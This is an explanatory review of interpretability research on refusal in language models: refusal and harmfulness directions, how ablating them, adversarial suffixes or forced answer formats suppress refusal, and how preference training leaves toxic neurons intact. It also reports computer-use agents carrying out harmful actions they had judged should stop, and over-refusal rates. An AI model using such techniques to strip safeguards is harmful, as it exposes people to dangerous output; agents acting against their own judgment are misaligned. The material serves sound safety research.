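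If the direction is also necessary, removing it should end refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they mostly stopped refusing after Arditi and colleagues removed the direction. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and also had another model judge whether each answer was harmful, because an answer without such a phrase can still be harmless. For example, with the direction removed, Gemma 7B answered a request for a bomb tutorial with what looks like a recipe for a bath bomb, and Llama 3 70B answered a request for proof that the Earth is flat by explaining that it is round.

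On another set of 159 harmful requests, six Llama 2 and Qwen models complied with at most 9.5% before the refusal direction was removed and with 61 to 80% afterwards. When the prompt began with the developer's default instructions, the modified Qwen models still complied with 78 to 84%, but the modified Llama 2 models complied with only 4 to 23%. Written instructions can therefore restore much of the refusal in Llama 2. Its default instructions contain explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's do not, but this doesn't fully explain the gap, because giving Llama 2's instructions to two Qwen models had little effect.

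Removing the direction lowered scores on general benchmarks by less than one percentage point on average. But all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

### Controlling refusal and deciding to refuse

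A direction can control an output without being how the model normally produces it. For example, adding a vector that directly raises the score of "I cannot" would produce refusals without affecting any judgement about the request. Arditi and colleagues guarded against this by excluding vectors close to the output. But removing a direction can also stop refusals just because it lies on the path from the decision to the answer, even if the decision is made elsewhere.

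It is also unclear what the direction represents. The harmful requests differ from the harmless ones in both harmfulness and whether the model refuses them, so the subtraction cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. Arditi and colleagues say the direction could stand for "harm" or "danger", or for something with no simple name. Later researchers have looked for a separate harmfulness direction.

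There is some evidence that unedited models use the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues studied an adversarial suffix, a string of mostly meaningless text that stops a model from refusing when added to the end of a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, the suffix reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length did not. The attention heads that contribute most to the direction normally attend to the request, but they attended to the suffix instead when it was present. Refusal and similarity to the direction therefore fell together without anyone editing the activations. However, the experiment covered only one model and one suffix.

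Where attention heads attend seems to matter a great deal when an unsteered model reads a harmful request, but it matters little to steering. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered three small models towards and away from refusal. Preventing the steering from changing where any head attended weakened its effect by only 8.8% on average, while preventing it from changing the information that the heads copied weakened the effect by 64%. The two findings come from experiments on different models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

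Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its refusal depends on that reasoning as well as on the refusal direction.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that there is only one refusal direction. They searched directly for refusal vectors instead of subtracting averages, using models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The vectors had to cause refusal when added and end it when removed, with little effect on answers to harmless requests.

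Their vectors had fewer side effects than difference-in-means vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing their vector lowered it only to 51.4. This suggests that the difference-in-means direction includes some components that are not necessary for refusal.

They then looked for whole regions of such vectors, called concept cones. A cone contains every combination

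λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

where the vectors *b* are perpendicular to each other. If b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model family they tested. They checked each cone by sampling 256 vectors from it. The weakest samples became less effective as they added dimensions, and this happened faster in smaller models.

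A cone does not prove that the model has several mechanisms for refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two coordinates is above 3, with harmful requests at (2, 2) and harmless ones at (0, 0). Adding any vector of length 4 from the upper right quarter raises the sum for a harmless request to at least 4, so the model refuses. Removing any direction in that quarter lowers the sum for a harmful request to 2 or less, so the model answers. Every direction in the cone passes both tests, even though refusal depends only on the sum.

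### Perpendicular but not independent

Removing an activation's component along one direction leaves its component along a perpendicular direction unchanged at that point, but can change it in later layers, because those layers can read one direction and write to the other. For example, suppose an activation is (2, 1) and a later MLP adds the first coordinate to the second, which gives (2, 3). If a researcher removes the component along (1, 0) before the MLP, the activation becomes (0, 1) and the MLP adds nothing, so the second coordinate ends at 1 instead of 3.

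Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction in real models that is perpendicular to the one from difference-in-means. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions *a* and *b* are representationally independent if, in every layer considered,

cos(x, a) = cos(x with b removed, a)

cos(x, b) = cos(x with a removed, b)

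Here "x with b removed" is the activation from a run in which the researcher removes *b* in every layer, so the comparison includes any indirect effects from earlier layers.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions that came close to meeting this standard, relative to both the difference-in-means direction and each other. They found several, all more effective than random vectors, although the later ones were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together reduced refusal further, but they had to remove four to have more effect than removing the difference-in-means direction alone. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not reduce refusal further.

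This is good evidence that refusal depends on several signals that are at least partly separate. Wollschläger and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that there are multiple distinct mechanisms, but independent signals can still contribute to the same final step, as the two coordinates do in the cone example. The search also discouraged interactions between the directions only at the last token of the prompt, so they could still affect each other elsewhere. All the vectors were trained on the same example answers and refusals, which the researchers had generated with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

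### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse harmless requests, such as those that lack necessary information or require something the model cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete requests, and requests that treat the model as a person. For each category, they subtracted the average activation on 32 ordinary requests from the average on 32 requests that the model should refuse.

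Many of the resulting directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. The full range was wide, as these examples from Gemma 2 9B show:

| Kinds of request | Cosine between their refusal directions |
| --- | --- |
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| General safety and help with crimes | 0.73 |
| Incomplete and beyond the model's abilities | 0.63 |
| Help with crimes and beyond the model's abilities | 0.48 |
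| Help with crimes and incomplete | 0.40 |
| General safety and incomplete | 0.13 |

Directions from different samples of the same category had average cosine similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories. The categories formed two main groups, one for harmful or inappropriate content and one for requests that are unclear or impossible to fulfil.

However, the cosines alone are weak evidence about mechanisms. Almost all the directions use the same pool of ordinary requests as their baseline, so the difference between two directions is mostly the difference between the two kinds of refused request, including their topic and wording as well as anything to do with refusal. The shared baseline also makes the directions more alike. Suppose the averages for hate speech, incomplete requests and ordinary requests differ from some common centre by three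 perpendicular vectors of equal length. The two refusal directions would then have a cosine of exactly 0.5, even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing in common.

Steering provides better evidence. Joad and colleagues added each of the 11 directions while three models responded to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, half of which the models already refused. The table gives the lowest and highest refusal rates across the directions.

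| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92–100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65–100% | 70–100% |
| Qwen 7B | 50–97% | 47–100% |

The low figures for Llama and Qwen come from the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect on how often Qwen refused. With the other ten directions, every rate was at least 85%. Very different directions therefore had nearly the same effect, although partly because strong steering made the models refuse almost everything. At a lower strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of the harmless requests, depending on the direction. Joad and colleagues see this as the same trade-off, which appears more gradually with some directions than with others.

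The directions also changed the reason the model gave for refusing. When the researchers asked how to steal money from an old lady, steering along the direction for incomplete requests made the model say that it did not understand. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it say that it was an AI and could not steal, and the general safety direction made it say that stealing is illegal and immoral. In Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person led the model to cite its own limitations in all 25 refusals the researchers classified, but in Llama and Qwen the most common reason with this direction was safety.

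### What remains without the safety direction

Joad and colleagues next removed a direction that they had derived from safety requests. This almost ended refusal in several safety categories, but much less so in most of the others:

| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B still refused | Llama 3 8B still refused | Qwen 7B still refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
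| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Impossible to determine | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |

Most of the refusal rates for non-safety requests are between about 30 and 50%, which suggests that these refusals depend partly on something other than the removed direction. The evidence is strongest for Gemma, because the researchers chose requests that Gemma had refused before the intervention and used the same ones for the other two models. For Llama and Qwen, the table therefore shows how much refusal remained but not how much the removal changed it. The division between safety and non-safety is also imperfect, since Llama still refused 43% of requests in one safety category.

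In a second test, Joad and colleagues removed each of the 11 category directions from Gemma. No removal ended refusal on more than 14% of the requests the model had refused, although adding any one of the directions had made it refuse nearly everything. Removing the general safety direction ended refusal on only 2%, while removing another direction from the same dataset ended it on 76%. The choice of examples to average can therefore greatly change the effect of removing a direction.

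Adding a direction is an easier test to pass than removing one. Suppose that later layers decide whether to refuse by reading a single direction *w*, and that a researcher uses another direction *d* whose cosine with *w* is *c*. Both have length 1. Adding α times *d* moves the activation by αc along *w*, so a larger α can make up for a small *c*. But if the activation is *s* times *w*, removing *d* leaves

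s(1 − c²)

along *w*. With a cosine of 0.5, adding twice as much of *d* has the full effect on *w*, while removing *d* leaves 75% of the original signal. Many directions can therefore cause refusal even if only a few can end it.

### One control, many reasons

The results are compatible if many features act on a shared mechanism that controls whether the model refuses, while the individual features influence why it refuses and how it words the refusal. Adding any vector that acts on the shared mechanism would then cause refusal, and the vector's other components could change the explanation.

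Two vectors can affect refusal through the same mechanism even when their cosine is low. The vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of only 0.1, but if refusal depends only on the first coordinate, adding either has the same effect on it. Cheng and colleagues found something similar in two models when they compared a difference-in-means vector with two kinds of trained steering vector. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections between model components that carried their effects overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and the connections identified for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of another. The researchers could set most of each vector's coordinates to zero with little loss, and the coordinates that mattered most overlapped more than chance would predict.

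Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features shared across categories. For each category, they ranked 16,384 latents by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on answered ones. Some latents ranked highly in every category, including latents for requests for harmful content or impossible knowledge. Others were specific to a category, such as latents for harassment or for transcribing audio. Steering with the average of a category's top ten latents also increased refusal overall, while random latents had much weaker effects.

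The size of the common core is uncertain. About 5.4% of all latents appeared among the top 1,000 for all 11 categories, so the categories shared nearly nine-tenths of each list. But most latents are zero for any one activation, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that hardly distinguish refused requests from answered ones, which could inflate the overlap. The interpretations are also uncertain, because another language model generated them from the texts that activated each latent most. It described one latent as responding to harmful public messages in one set of texts and to requests for unsupported media in another.

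### Refusing because the prompt says so

This common control may not extend to refusals that follow an instruction in the prompt. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals that follow an instruction to refuse everything. Under such an instruction, a model may refuse even to explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. For each kind of refusal, they asked how many dimensions they could add or remove before further ones did little to improve control.

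One dimension was enough to control refusals of harmful requests in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Several different directions worked about equally well, which is consistent with the cones of refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. Even five dimensions did not reliably control refusals that the models were instructed to give. Removing those dimensions had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent.

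Wang and colleagues conclude that instructed refusal has a more complex structure, but they extracted the directions for harmful requests from activations at the end of the prompt, and those for general refusal by comparing activations at the end of complete refusals and answers. The second method may capture what a finished refusal looks like rather than what makes a model begin one, so a simple direction for instructed refusal might still exist.

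They also found, independently of this comparison, that removing the safety directions worked well on harmful requests but had little effect on instructed refusals. Similarly, after Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 2, default instructions restored much of the refusal. Refusals that come from training and refusals that come from the prompt may therefore work differently inside the model, even when their wording is almost the same.

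## Whether models recognise harm separately from refusing it

A chat model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb could be representing that the request is harmful, that it is about to decline, or both. Harm and refusal usually go together, so the useful cases are those where a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of case from chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The requests in this comparison contained no tricks for getting round refusal.

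### Two positions in the prompt

Chat software marks the end of the user's turn by adding a few tokens after the request. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when these markers are missing, which suggests that refusal often forms at the markers. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the full prompt, including the markers. Attention can bring information from the whole request to either position.

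They first took the requests that the model handled as intended, and found the centre of the activations for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones. They could then score the activation *h* of any other request by which centre it was closer to:

score(h) = cos(h, centre of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, centre of answered harmless requests)

The exceptions changed sides between the two positions:

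| Request | Last token of the request | Last token of the full prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, but the model answers | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

So activations group by harmfulness at the end of the request, and by the model's response at the end of the prompt. The researchers also checked the neighbouring tokens, but the last token of the request was the only one where both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in every model.

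Alarming words probably do not explain the grouping at the end of the request. Models often refuse harmless requests, such as a question about killing a computer process, because they sound dangerous. If the activations tracked only words like "kill", these requests should fall near the harmful ones.

The grouping of activations at the end of the prompt is harder to interpret. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges that these activations might also track harmfulness, and that the exceptions might be requests the model has misclassified. The model would then have to classify a request correctly at one token and incorrectly a few tokens later, which seems unlikely but is possible.

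### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones at the last token of the request. They computed a refusal direction in the same way at the last token of the whole prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1. But adding either direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, so the refusals alone don't show that the directions represent different things.

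To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues turned each request into a question about harm. For example, they told the model that a user wants to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. "No", which resembles a refusal, now means that the request is harmless. Adding a direction that makes the request seem more harmful should therefore produce "Certainly", while adding one that makes the model produce words of refusal should produce "No".

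| Request in the question | Without steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges the request. A direction that only encouraged words of refusal would leave the answer about the cake at "No", and one that only encouraged agreement would not make the model refuse ordinary harmless requests. A change in how harmful the request seems explains both effects.

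The test is less informative about the refusal direction. Adding it changes the answer about the bomb to "No", which taken literally means that bomb-making is harmless. The direction probably raises the score of "No" itself, but this could also hide a change in judgement. If steering made the cake seem slightly more harmful while strongly favouring "No", the answer would still be "No". Neutral answers, such as "blue" for harmful and "green" for harmless, would give a clearer result.

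In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction may simply elicit words that mean refusal, and that without the forced choice the model can sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No". The name "refusal direction" therefore describes the direction's effect better than what the model represents.

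### Recognising harm without refusing

A model's internal signal that a request is harmful can remain when the model stops refusing. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed this signal. They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong.

They used this to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the group its activation falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. On harmful requests that used persuasion to avoid refusal, Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard reached 75% accuracy with Qwen2's activations, while Llama Guard reached 17.8%. This was one of Latent Guard's strongest results. Across the different methods of avoiding refusal, they describe the two detectors as comparable, with Latent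 Guard sometimes better. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes a more elaborate detector that combines harm-related neurons from several layers. This detector outperformed open safety models on several benchmarks with 250 times fewer trainable parameters.

The success of a detector or probe does not show that the model acts on the information it finds. In *SafeDepth* (2026), probes could detect harmful intent at intermediate layers, yet altering the computation in later layers could still change whether the model responded safely.

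Agents that operate computers show a similar gap in their behaviour. *SEAM* (2026) tested them on tasks where information spread over several screens made an action harmful. The agents carried out 18 to 51% of the harmful actions, and in 81 to 89% of those cases they had said, when asked, that the task should stop. Those that reasoned in writing sometimes noted the problem but went ahead. Without written reasoning, agents judged much less accurately, saying to stop on 62 to 73% of harmful tasks but also on 38 to 44% of harmless counterparts. Agents may form some of these judgements only when asked, so the results do not prove that they recognised the harm while acting.

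### From specific dangers to harmful requests

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) proposes an explanation of where a model's general representation of harm comes from. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a more interpretable substitute for its MLPs, with 30 million features that resemble the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They traced how these features influence one another on a given prompt, then tested the proposed connections by intervening in the original model.

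When someone asks Claude how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with "make", these activate features for making a bomb and then for requests about dangerous weapons. More general features for harmful requests and refusals activate next, making Claude more likely to start its answer with "I", the usual first word of its refusals. Claude will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for using them together because mixing them produces a toxic gas, so it has to recognise that the combination is dangerous.

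Features for particular dangers, such as software backdoors, mostly respond to text like that used in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. General "harmful request" features mostly respond to harmful requests in conversations with an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects them to the general features, which then trigger refusal.

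As further support, the researchers found very few refusal features when they trained the feature dictionary only on pretraining text. But this could be because such text contains few refusals for the dictionary to learn from. Comparing the same features in Claude before and after its later training would be a more direct test. The tracing method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes.

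Research on open models supports the claim that models recognise harm before they refuse, but not necessarily the account of how this develops. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) used sparse autoencoders on two chat models to find separate sets of features for harm and refusal, and showed that the harm features affect the refusal features. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* examined borderline requests that Gemma 2 2B normally answers. Strengthening a latent for infectious disease made the model refuse to answer a question about a laboratory experiment, and the refusal was about infectious disease.

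### Does the direction track danger?

A direction that controls refusal might track phrasing rather than danger. Suppose a researcher derives one by comparing refusals such as "I can't" with agreement such as "Of course". These phrases usually come before different kinds of text, so the direction could respond to whether a sentence is a command or a statement. The researcher could test this by changing "bomb" to "candle" in otherwise identical sentences, and writing each sentence as both a command and a statement. If the grammar affected a sentence's score along the direction more than the object did, the direction would be a poor measure of danger.

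This objection is weaker against the direction that Arditi and colleagues found, because they compared requests with other requests. But the reply-inversion test suggests that their direction may still not represent danger. The same test makes phrasing an unlikely explanation for the harmfulness direction, since a change in grammatical style should not make a model answer that baking a cake could cause harm.

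Features that appear to represent harm can respond to something broader. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers would naturally label "harmful request". It responded about as strongly to a question about the contents of *The Anarchist Cookbook* as to one about how to make a bomb. When they asked how to detect a bomb, spelling "bomb" with spaces between the letters, Claude refused and replied as though they had asked it to create explosives. They could not find the cause. The model's representation of harm can therefore be wrong, even if it is separate from refusal.

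### Training the two signals together

If a model can recognise harm without refusing, training might make refusal follow recognition more reliably. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *HARC* with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They first found that the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions varies by layer. In Llama, the two were most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so the directions may partly capture differences in style.

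The researchers then examined three kinds of attack that got past refusal. One weakened the refusal signal in the prompt but left the harmfulness signal active, as Zhao and colleagues had found. Another weakened the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active, and the last weakened both. The second pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that the refusal signal alone determines whether the model refuses, because the model complied while that signal was active.

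Chua and colleagues also measured both signals over the first 32 tokens of the answer. The harmfulness signal was clear there for two of the attacks, including the one that had hidden it in the prompt. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, but the signal may partly reflect the harmful words already written, which the model reads as it continues. The refusal signal was also strong during these answers, although the model kept complying. They argue that it appears too late to change the response, but the direction measured during an answer may instead represent something other than a decision to refuse.

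Their training method, Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling (HARC), strengthens both signals on harmful requests. It adds this penalty for each one:

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, p_ref is the cosine between the activation at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction, and *m* is a target value. If *m* is 0.5, p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the harmfulness term is zero and the refusal term is 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the penalty is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes positive values of either signal towards zero. HARC also applies similar penalties during the answer, trains the model on explicit refusals, and keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

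A model could reduce the penalty by raising each signal independently because, despite the formula's name, it does not make one signal depend on the other. Chua and colleagues say that the coupling happens indirectly during training, and the two directions did become more similar in the layers they trained.

The results were better than those of ordinary fine-tuning on the same data:

| Model and training | Attacks that succeeded | Refusals on a test for over-refusal |
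| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Average scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Training only on the prompt or only on the answer reduced harmful responses by about as much as training on both. The main benefit of using both was fewer refusals of harmless requests.

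HARC worked least well against the attack that left both signals weak. That attack still succeeded 29% of the time in Llama and 34% in Qwen. This fits the researchers' view that HARC strengthens recognition the model already has but cannot create it where it is missing. Someone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples. The experiments did not include attacks designed to defeat HARC.

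### When the answer has to be a letter

The required answer format can also prevent refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, along with open-ended versions that left out the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B refused some of the open-ended versions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they had refused in open-ended form as on the others, so the refusals did not reflect a lack of knowledge.

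At layer 11 of Llama, open-ended questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The multiple-choice versions had a similarity of about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless questions. The difference was much smaller in Qwen, where there were few questions to compare.

The instruction to reply with only a letter reduced refusal more than the answer options did. With the options present but no instruction about format, Llama gave a probability of about 0.5 to "I", which starts nearly all its refusals. Adding the instruction reduced that probability to about 0.05. Disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters restored a little of the refusal, raising the probability of "I" from below 0.01 to about 0.05. The same intervention had no such effect in Qwen.

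Epifantsev and colleagues present their results as an extension of the separation between harmfulness and refusal. But they measured only the refusal direction, so it is unclear whether the model still recognised the questions as hazardous or the instruction weakened that recognition too. Measuring the harmfulness direction on the same questions would help to distinguish these possibilities.

Refusal can affect a model's answers even to multiple-choice questions. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two options each. It answered all of them correctly, but accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement that the user intended to cause harm. In about 93% of these cases, a feature for correct answers was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, so the model usually still represented which answer was right.

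The researchers traced the errors to an interaction between features that detect harm and one they call "refuse and redirect". Together, these reduced how much certain heads attended to the correct answer. Steering against the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%, while weakening the harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not reliably help. The two kinds of feature therefore have different roles, although Goel and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. The 48.1% accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, which suggests that the mechanism disrupts the choice rather than systematically selecting the wrong answer. The base model answered every question correctly, so the effect probably depends on later training.

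### Stored apart, or marked as harmful?

These experiments support the view that models represent forbidden content alongside related permitted content and add a signal of harm. Chen and Lindsey found that a feature for bombs was more active on a harmless question about detecting a bomb, which Claude answered, than on a request about making one, which it refused. The multiple-choice results also show that a model can use the same hazardous knowledge whether or not it would refuse an open-ended question.

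Suppose one coordinate represents a request's topic and another represents its harmfulness. Detecting a bomb might be at (5, 0), making a bomb at (5, 2), and poisoning a cake at (0, 2). Making a bomb is closer to detecting one than to poisoning a cake, but the second coordinate still separates the harmful requests from the harmless one. The separate groups that Zhao and colleagues found are therefore compatible with shared storage. In this example, steering along the harmfulness direction would change only the second coordinate.

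*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions vary between kinds of harm, while refusal directions are more consistent. A model may therefore represent harmfulness with several related directions instead of one. It also has to recognise when they apply. For example, bleach and ammonia are ordinary cleaning products, but using them together is dangerous.

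## What training against a behaviour leaves in place

A chat model usually learns about bombs, insults and fraud in pretraining, before anyone trains it to refuse or avoid them. The later training could erase this knowledge, or it could leave it in the weights and only stop it from reaching the output. The two results look the same on ordinary prompts, so researchers have to look inside the model or try to bring the behaviour back to tell them apart.

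### How developers train against a behaviour

In the simplest method, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and train the model to predict the refusals, just as it learned to predict other text.

Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the version that researchers have studied most closely from the inside, minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

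Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it was in the original model. The loss depends on the weights only through the probabilities of these answers, so any change to the weights that shifts the probabilities in this way lowers it, whether or not the change removes what produced the rejected answer.

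Of these methods, only unlearning aims to remove something the model has learned. One common version raises the model's prediction error on the material to forget and lowers it on material to keep. Another, RMU, disrupts the model's activations on harmful prompts and preserves them on others.

### Toxic neurons after preference training

The best-known evidence that preference training leaves a behaviour in place comes from a small, old model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied toxic language in GPT-2 Medium. They treated the output of each MLP as a sum over its neurons:

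MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = f(kᵢ·x)

The vector kᵢ determines what neuron *i* responds to, and the neuron adds vᵢ to the residual stream. The function *f* leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings most negative ones close to zero.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then looked for neurons whose *v* pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these neurons raised the scores of swear words and insults. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model had an average toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting one neuron's *v* from the last layer lowered the average to 0.305.

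They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered the score to 0.208. But the weights hardly changed. Every set, including the *k* and *v* of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training. Tiny changes in many earlier neurons had added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the region where the toxic neurons respond.

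For example, suppose a toxic neuron has *k* = (1, 0) and the residual stream is (3, 2), so the neuron's activation is about 3. If training adds an offset of (−2.6, 0), the activation drops to about 0.4. The neuron now adds much less of its toxic vector, although its weights haven't changed. Multiplying *k* by 10 would raise the activation again, to 4.

Lee and colleagues amplified seven toxic neurons in the trained model. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, almost the original level, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. The close match is partly luck, because it depends on how many neurons they chose and how much they amplified them. They give no result for amplifying the same neurons in the original model. But the experiment shows that the toxic vectors still worked after training.

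### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that lower activation in toxic neurons explains only a small part of how much DPO reduces toxicity. In four models without DPO training, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations. If DPO worked mainly through these neurons, toxicity should have fallen about as much as it does with DPO, but it fell much less.

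| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |

In all four models, DPO slightly changed the activations of neurons throughout the network. A little over half of these shifts reduced toxicity, and the rest increased it. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether their *v* pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activation was positive or negative. Changing all four groups at once reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more. This is not very surprising, because together the groups contain every neuron whose shift reduced toxicity.

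Both studies found that the neurons' output vectors barely change, but they differ on what the small shifts achieve. According to Lee and colleagues, the shifts mainly keep the residual stream away from a few toxic neurons. The later results suggest that many small pushes away from toxicity add up to most of the benefit, even if the toxic neurons behave much as before.

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only thinly masks harmful capabilities, so that small disruptions anywhere in a model might bring them back. Both studies trained base models against toxic language with DPO alone, so they are weak evidence about current chat models, which go through several kinds of training.

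### Changing mainly the first few words

Another result from 2024 concerns refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in an answer safety training has its effect. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written out. At each token of an answer, they compared the next-token predictions of a chat model with those of its base model, using the KL divergence:

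KL = Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens *w*, with *p* for the chat model and *q* for the base model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were much like the base model's.

A few words of refusal were also enough to make the base models behave safely. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when it was made to begin its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had already learned in pretraining how a text continues after such an opening, so safety training could succeed just by making them produce the opening.

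Qi and colleagues give two reasons why training mainly changes how an answer begins. People who write example answers do not normally start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses immediately never writes the middle of a harmful answer, so it never gets a low rating for one.

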